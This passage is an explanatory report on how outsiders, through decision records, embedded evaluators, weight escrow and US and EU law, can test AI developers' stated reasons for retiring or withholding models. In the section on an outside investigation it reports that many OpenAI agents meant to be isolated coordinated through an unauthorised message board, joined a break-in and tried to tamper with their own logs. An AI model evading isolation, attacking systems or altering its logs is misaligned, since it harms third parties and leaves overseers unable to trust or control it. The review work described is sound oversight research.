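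Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose. In the 2025 edition, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a developer can earn a point by naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. Such disclosure is useful, but if the index scored disclosures after a model's release the same way, a developer that gave a false reason for retiring a model would score higher than one that gave no reason.

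### Rules that companies can revise

A rule published in advance, like OpenAI's Critical threshold, makes a reason easier to test, but the company can usually change the rule. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the commitment to pause training in some circumstances. If Anthropic later kept training in those circumstances, it could truthfully say that its policy didn't require a pause, but only because it had changed the policy.

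A company may have good reasons to revise a rule, since it learns more about the risks as its models improve. Outsiders can check whether a revision matters by applying both versions to the decision, though the company would have to keep every old version public. The revision matters only if the two versions lead to different results. The company then has to explain the revision and support that explanation with a separate decision record.

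Outsiders can also test Anthropic's argument for the rewrite, which depends on less careful developers continuing to train models while Anthropic paused. If those developers all stopped, Anthropic would have to restore the commitment or find another reason not to.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best recent example of what outside reviewers can establish. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

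They confirmed the central facts that about 1,200 agents OpenAI meant to keep isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

They also found a way to check whether OpenAI had given them enough material. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted this limitation, OpenAI invited them back and provided a broader set. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. A reviewer could test decision records similarly, by choosing retirements at random and asking for the emails and minutes behind each one.

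The agents had tried to tamper with their own logs, and the reviewers could not rule out that some succeeded. The reviewers also relied heavily on AI agents to read the material because it was so long. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk called this AI analysis "very credulous", because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

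OpenAI reserved the right to remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. The reviewers wrote at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside reviewers had affected some of their judgements about the wording and redactions, though they stood by their findings.

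The report's scope was the biggest limit on using it to test OpenAI's stated reasons. The agreement covered seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and why. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and plans for fixing the problem. The report therefore confirms that the break-in, which OpenAI cited as a reason for pausing training, happened, but it doesn't show how OpenAI's executives decided to pause or what else they discussed.

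OpenAI published its own report on the same day, but Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that it contained little reflection on the company's decision-making or safety culture.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same with "employee-like access". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as of 5 October both companies were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, although Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

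Anthropic has since kept much of its promise. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can criticise them publicly without revealing what was removed.

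METR's access would help it test some reasons more than others. If Anthropic said it had withheld a model because of failed safety tests, METR could probably see the tests and talk to the people who ran them. But Anthropic doesn't let METR see legally privileged information, so if a lawsuit had led to a decision, METR couldn't read the messages to and from the company's lawyers, which might be the best evidence.

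Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish. Faculty, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that companies with such commercial ties shouldn't do the job.

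The agreements OpenAI announced with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November fall well short of what Altman promised. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four organizations could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to staff it hadn't already approved, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

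Apollo's terms could make a hidden reason hard to report. Suppose an employee told Apollo that OpenAI had changed a safety test for commercial reasons. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but readers would not know what information was missing.

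Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The most promising plan is a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, that OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models. Depending on the details, this could help outsiders judge explanations like the one OpenAI gave for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

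Outside reviewers have publicly rejected a company's reasoning before. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized, among other things, the small sample and the wording of a survey Anthropic had relied on. It has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report, according to its list of publications. Reviewers could examine a model's retirement in much the same way, by comparing the stated reason with the company's data.

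### Keeping retired models for later tests

Once a company retires a model, outsiders usually can't test claims about how it behaved. Old transcripts show what the model did, but not what it would have done in other circumstances. The investigators at OpenAI, for example, couldn't question the main model involved in the break-in because OpenAI had encrypted it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

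Testing the replacement would be a poor substitute for testing the original model. Ku and Siddiqui compared a Llama model with the replacement recommended by its host, Groq. Each model had to approve or decline fifty cases, and in 19 of them (38 percent) the two usually reached different decisions. The models ran with different settings, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is a good reason not to assume that a successor behaves like the original.

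Escrow would solve much of this problem. A developer would give an encrypted copy of the weights to a custodian, such as a university or government institute, and the key to a second organisation. Approved researchers could put questions to the model but not copy its weights. If the developer had published a hash of the weights while the model was in service, researchers could confirm that they were testing the same weights. They would also need the model's written instructions, safety filters and software, because the weights alone don't reproduce what customers used.

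Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights doesn't give outsiders access to them. Mowshowitz suggests the company could arrange for others to take over the weights if it closed. He opposes publishing them, partly because they contain trade secrets.

Escrow would be most useful for testing reasons about the model itself. Researchers could check whether GPT-4o handled crises worse than its successors, or whether GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than the models released before and after it. They couldn't use escrow to check whether few people had used a model, because usage depends on customers.

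### Confidentiality, security and candour

Decision records would contain commercial secrets, such as how many processors a model uses. A company could limit what it reveals by hashing each entry separately and then publishing one hash of the whole list. It could later release its reasons, prove they were in the original record, and keep the processor figures secret. An outside reviewer could read those figures and report only whether they supported the reasons. METR (2026) did something similar when it read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions. Some disputes will remain, since the public may need the secret figures to judge the company's reasons.

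Outside reviewers can create security risks. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using AI models, though it found no further compromise. OpenAI reported that a testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured an environment, which let models reach the public internet. Companies can reduce these risks by making reviewers work on site. In a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring, the researchers used devices that never left the premises, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The security objection is more serious for model weights than for records. A stolen decision record might embarrass a company or help its competitors, but nobody could use it to run a dangerous model. An escrowed model that is good at hacking would need much stronger protection, and the developer might reasonably insist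 on keeping the only copy on its premises while somebody else held the key.

The hardest objection to outside review is that managers will write more guarded reasons if they expect outsiders to read them. Lawyers would advise them to leave out anything that could support a lawsuit, and the real discussion might move to phone calls. Employees may also be afraid to talk to reviewers. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

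Companies could encourage candour by keeping records sealed for a few years and protecting staff who speak to reviewers. Anthropic has already shared internal criticism with an outside reviewer, giving METR (2025) an unredacted draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams for a review of its 2025 sabotage risk report. But some managers will still write as little as they can, so records should have to include figures as well as explanations. Even if Tarn's managers had cited only low use, they would have had to attach dated usage figures for Heron and the models they kept, and to name a condition for bringing Heron back. Outsiders could still have checked the timing, the similar cases, the figures and Tarn's later conduct.

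## Laws that reach false or missing reasons

Decision records and outside reviews mostly depend on companies' consent, but laws don't. A law can require a company to give a reason, punish it for giving a false one, or let somebody obtain the evidence. A law that does only one of these is easy to evade. A company can obey a ban on false reasons by saying nothing, and it can satisfy a duty to give reasons with a plausible excuse that nobody can check.

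### Duties to give reasons

The European Union already requires online platforms to explain some of their decisions. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, a hosting service (a company that stores what its users post) must give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes a user's post or suspends an account. The statement must include the facts the company relied on and the law or term the user broke. The article has applied since February 2024. If a company breaches it, users can complain to a national regulator or claim compensation for any losses the breach caused.

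Article 17 would not cover the retirement of a model. It applies only when a company acts because a user's material is illegal or breaks the company's terms, and OpenAI didn't accuse users of either when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. A user whose account OpenAI closed over what they had typed would have a better claim, though it is debatable whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

A second law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), protects businesses that sell through platforms. Article 4 requires a platform that restricts or suspends its service to a business to give written reasons by the time the restriction or suspension takes effect. A platform that ends the service altogether must give written reasons at least 30 days beforehand, with a few exceptions (law firm Eubelius, *More protection for undertakings that offer goods and services through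 online platforms*). The business can use the platform's complaints system, try mediation or go to court.

Companies that buy access to models would benefit from a rule like this, but the regulation covers only services that connect businesses with consumers, such as marketplaces and app stores. A company that uses GPT-5 through the API isn't covered, because it buys from OpenAI rather than selling through it. Article 4 might apply if OpenAI removed the company's product from an app store inside ChatGPT. The EU's legal database still listed the regulation as in force in September 2026, although the European Commission had proposed repealing it.

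The EU's AI Act doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to explain why they withdrew one. They must document their models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission, which enforces them, gained the power to impose fines a year later. The closest duty to explaining a withdrawal is in Article 20, which covers "high-risk" systems such as hiring software. A provider that withdraws one for breaking the rules will have to inform the businesses using it, but this doesn't apply yet.

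Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Before releasing a powerful model, those that sign the code's safety chapter must tell the Commission's AI Office why they consider the model's risks acceptable. They must also record how and why they change their safety frameworks. They don't have to justify retiring a model, even a popular one, and much of what they write goes to officials rather than the public.

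California law imposes a narrow duty on large AI developers to give reasons. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an AI developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework for its most powerful models. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. The main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

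This could help outsiders when a company revises its own rules, but only if the company uses the revised document to comply with SB 53. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025, so its rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy two months later may not have triggered the duty.

### Reasons given to investors

In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that company directors can be liable for misstating their reasons. A bank was merging into a company that owned 85 percent of it, and the other shareholders would have to give up their shares for $42 each. The directors asked them to vote for the merger, saying the board had approved it because it offered a "high" value. Sandberg, a shareholder, sued, alleging that the directors didn't believe this and had backed the merger to keep their seats. A jury decided that the shares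 were worth $60 each.

The directors argued that a reason containing a word like "high" was too vague to be false. Justice David Souter disagreed in the majority opinion, which the legal website Justia reproduces. He wrote that statements of reasons are "factual in two senses". The directors had made one claim about the price and another about why they approved it. Courts can test both claims using minutes, the directors' other statements and circumstantial evidence.

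Those two claims match the first two conditions of accuracy, that the cited fact is true and that it helped cause the decision. Souter also allowed shareholders to sue over a reason that is "misleadingly incomplete", which comes close to the third condition. For example, the directors had disclosed to shareholders that they would keep their seats after the merger, but not that they could have expected to lose those seats if they opposed it.

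But Sandberg also had to show that the directors had misled shareholders about the price, because a hidden motive is not enough by itself. The Court feared that companies would otherwise face endless lawsuits over what their directors privately thought. If $42 had been a high price, directors who recommended it only to keep their seats would have escaped liability. A developer that uses a true usage figure as a pretext could escape liability in the same way.

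Sandberg still lost. The majority owner had enough votes to approve the merger without her, so in the Court's view the false statement had not caused the merger. She argued that the owner would have dropped the plan without the smaller shareholders' support. The Court refused to consider what the directors would have done, because the issues would be "hazy" and reliable evidence rare. Outsiders face the same difficulty when they ask whether a company would have retired a model without the fact it cited.

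The Court considered statements of belief again in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about the documents companies file when they sell shares to the public. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had written that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later sued over some of its dealings with drug manufacturers. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but such an opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about what it knew or how it formed the opinion. A developer that tells investors it believes hardly anyone wanted an old model could therefore be liable if it had never looked at the usage figures, even if its executives believed what they wrote.

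A company that gives no reason for retiring a model usually takes less legal risk than one that gives only part of the reason. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't use a central part of Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, to sue over an omission unless it makes something the company did say misleading.

### Reasons given to customers

Federal law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, act against deceptive business practices. The FTC has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and affect their choices, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. Customers can't sue under this law themselves. California's false advertising and unfair competition laws allow private lawsuits, as The National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 1050, Requiring AI ‘Synthetic Performers’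 Disclosures in Advertising* notes, but the person suing must have lost money or property.

SB 53 covers AI companies' safety statements more directly. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most powerful models, or about how they manage that risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

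This ban would probably cover OpenAI's statements about applying its framework to Astra. It is less certain that it covers Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview, because SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack by a hacker who closely directed the model might not count. The ban doesn't cover statements about low usage, running costs or a shortage of processors unless the company links them to catastrophic risk.

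The ban also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A California Assembly committee analysis shows that legislators added this exception while amending the bill and also cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation. In early 2026, Anthropic's sales were running at $19 billion a year, or more than $1 million every half hour.

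One reader of the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban gives companies a reason not to talk about catastrophic risk at all. The good-faith exception reduces that worry, and large developers can't stay completely silent, because they must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. But SB 53 doesn't require them to explain a retirement, so the objection has some force in that case.

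Two invented statements show how differently these laws treat investors and users. Suppose Tarn retires a model called Plover because it gives dangerous medical advice. Tarn then sells shares to the public and writes in the sale documents that it retired Plover because the model was losing money. Plover was actually profitable, so the cited fact and the reason are both false. Investors would also want to know that Tarn had dropped a profitable product over a danger that might lead to lawsuits, so people who bought the shares would have a strong claim.

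Their case would be harder if Plover really had been losing money. They would then have to argue that the statement was a half-truth because Tarn left out the dangerous advice.

Tarn tells its users that it is retiring Plover because only 1 percent of them choose it, and the figure is correct. The FTC could argue that this misled people who might otherwise have stopped trusting Tarn's other models. Tarn would reply that its users were losing Plover whatever the reason, so the explanation didn't affect any purchase. A user who paid before the statement would struggle to show that it caused them any loss. SB 53 wouldn't help either, since bad advice given to one person at a time is not a catastrophic risk. The investors would therefore have a better claim over Tarn's explanation than the people who took the advice.

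All the laws in this table are in force in December 2026.

| Law | Who can invoke it | Reasons that escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 14(a), on shareholder votes | Shareholders and the US markets regulator, the SEC | A pretext that misleads nobody about its subject; anything unconnected with a vote |
| Section 11, on public share sales | Buyers of those shares | Reasons given outside the sale documents |
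| Rule 10b-5, on securities fraud | Buyers and sellers of shares, and the SEC | Honest mistakes; complete silence |
| FTC Act | The FTC | Reasons that would not affect customers' choices |
| California's consumer laws | State and local prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | In private lawsuits, reasons that cost the person suing nothing |
| SB 53's ban | California's attorney general | Cost, capacity, low usage and smaller harms |

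### How a court found an official reason contrived

In 2018, US Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court concluded by five votes to four that this reason "seems to have been contrived".

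The evidence came from internal records and testimony. Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, many months before the Justice Department asked for it. His staff looked for another department to make the request, but officials at Justice and Homeland Security turned them down. The Justice Department asked only after Ross had approached the attorney general, and it then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data. Ross's reason failed two of the tests that outsiders can apply to developers, which are checking the timing and comparing internal records with public statements.

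The Court sent Ross's decision back to the department because his stated reason didn't match the rest of the evidence. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials often have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, and that judges can't reject a decision just for that. The Court didn't say that a citizenship question was unlawful, but the government dropped the question after the ruling.

The ruling applies the Administrative Procedure Act, which binds federal agencies but not companies. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Act's rules on court review. A challenger to the same department's order against Claude Fable 5 would therefore have had to argue that the order was unconstitutional or exceeded the department's powers, even though officials gave reporters reasons that weren't in the letter.

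Private companies face a similar inquiry when they dismiss someone. In an American discrimination case, the employer gives a legitimate reason and the employee can try to prove it is a pretext, for example by showing that the company kept others who had done the same thing. The Supreme Court held in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000) that jurors who find the reason false may infer that the employer was hiding discrimination. They don't have to, because an employer might lie to hide something merely embarrassing.

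### Obtaining the evidence

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath, a process called discovery. The families suing over ChatGPT could use it to ask why OpenAI retired GPT-4o, if a judge agrees that the question is relevant to their claims. OpenAI could withhold confidential legal advice, and a judge could keep other documents from the public. In most federal securities cases, investors get no discovery until a judge rules that their claim can proceed, so they need fairly good evidence of a false statement before they can see the company's files.

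California also limits how a jury can use a model's retirement as evidence. Under its evidence rules, a safety measure taken after an accident can't be used to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix things. The state's highest court has refused to apply this rule to product-defect claims that don't require proof of negligence. If OpenAI did retire GPT-4o partly because of harm, that fact would be less damaging in negligence claims than in these defect claims, so admitting it might hurt the company less than it seems.

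Employees can supply evidence without a lawsuit, but SB 53's special protections cover only the few whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. An engineer who knew that Tarn had retired a model to free processors would not normally qualify. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly covers reports of legal violations, and giving users a misleading reason is not always illegal.

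SB 53 also requires covered employees to report to California's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers or colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR. Even if the employees OpenAI dismissed in October held qualifying jobs, talking to such evaluators would not by itself seem to meet this requirement.

If an employee whom SB 53 protects shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A developer that had both an illegal and a legitimate reason can therefore win, but only if it proves that the legitimate reason was sufficient by itself. Judges have to decide this counterfactual question, which is the kind the Supreme Court avoided in *Virginia Bankshares*, but doubt counts against the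 developer because it bears the burden of proof.

Regulators can demand evidence without waiting for a lawsuit or a whistleblower. On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). A source told the New York Times that the agency was examining whether the companies had broken the laws on unfair and deceptive practices. Those laws also cover misleading the public about what a product can do, according to the Times article, which The Indian Express reproduced as *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that the inquiry extended to METR, whose reviews supply some of the best outside evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI.

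In October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing material, and that it planned to question top executives. These demands could produce evidence about OpenAI's training pauses, which the company attributed partly to security incidents. They are less likely to show why either company retired an unpopular model. The FTC normally keeps what it collects confidential, so the public may learn little unless the agency sues or announces a settlement.

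The European Commission can also demand documents from developers under the AI Act and fine them for misleading answers. Large developers regularly send California summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in using their own models internally. The state could compare these with a company's public explanation for holding a model back, but SB 53 exempts the summaries from public records requests. A developer that redacts part of a document it must publish under SB 53 has to keep the full version for five years. That would preserve evidence about safety decisions, though not about most retirements.

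*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government ways to check their claims. It recommends that the state strengthen its system for evaluating models and assessing companies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws on the most powerful models in California, New York and Illinois. Illinois is due to start requiring audits of developers in 2028, so the requirement does not apply in December 2026. If the auditors can see how a company applied its safety framework, they could check a reason like the one OpenAI gave for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but they would have no obvious cause to ask whether a retired model was really too expensive to keep.
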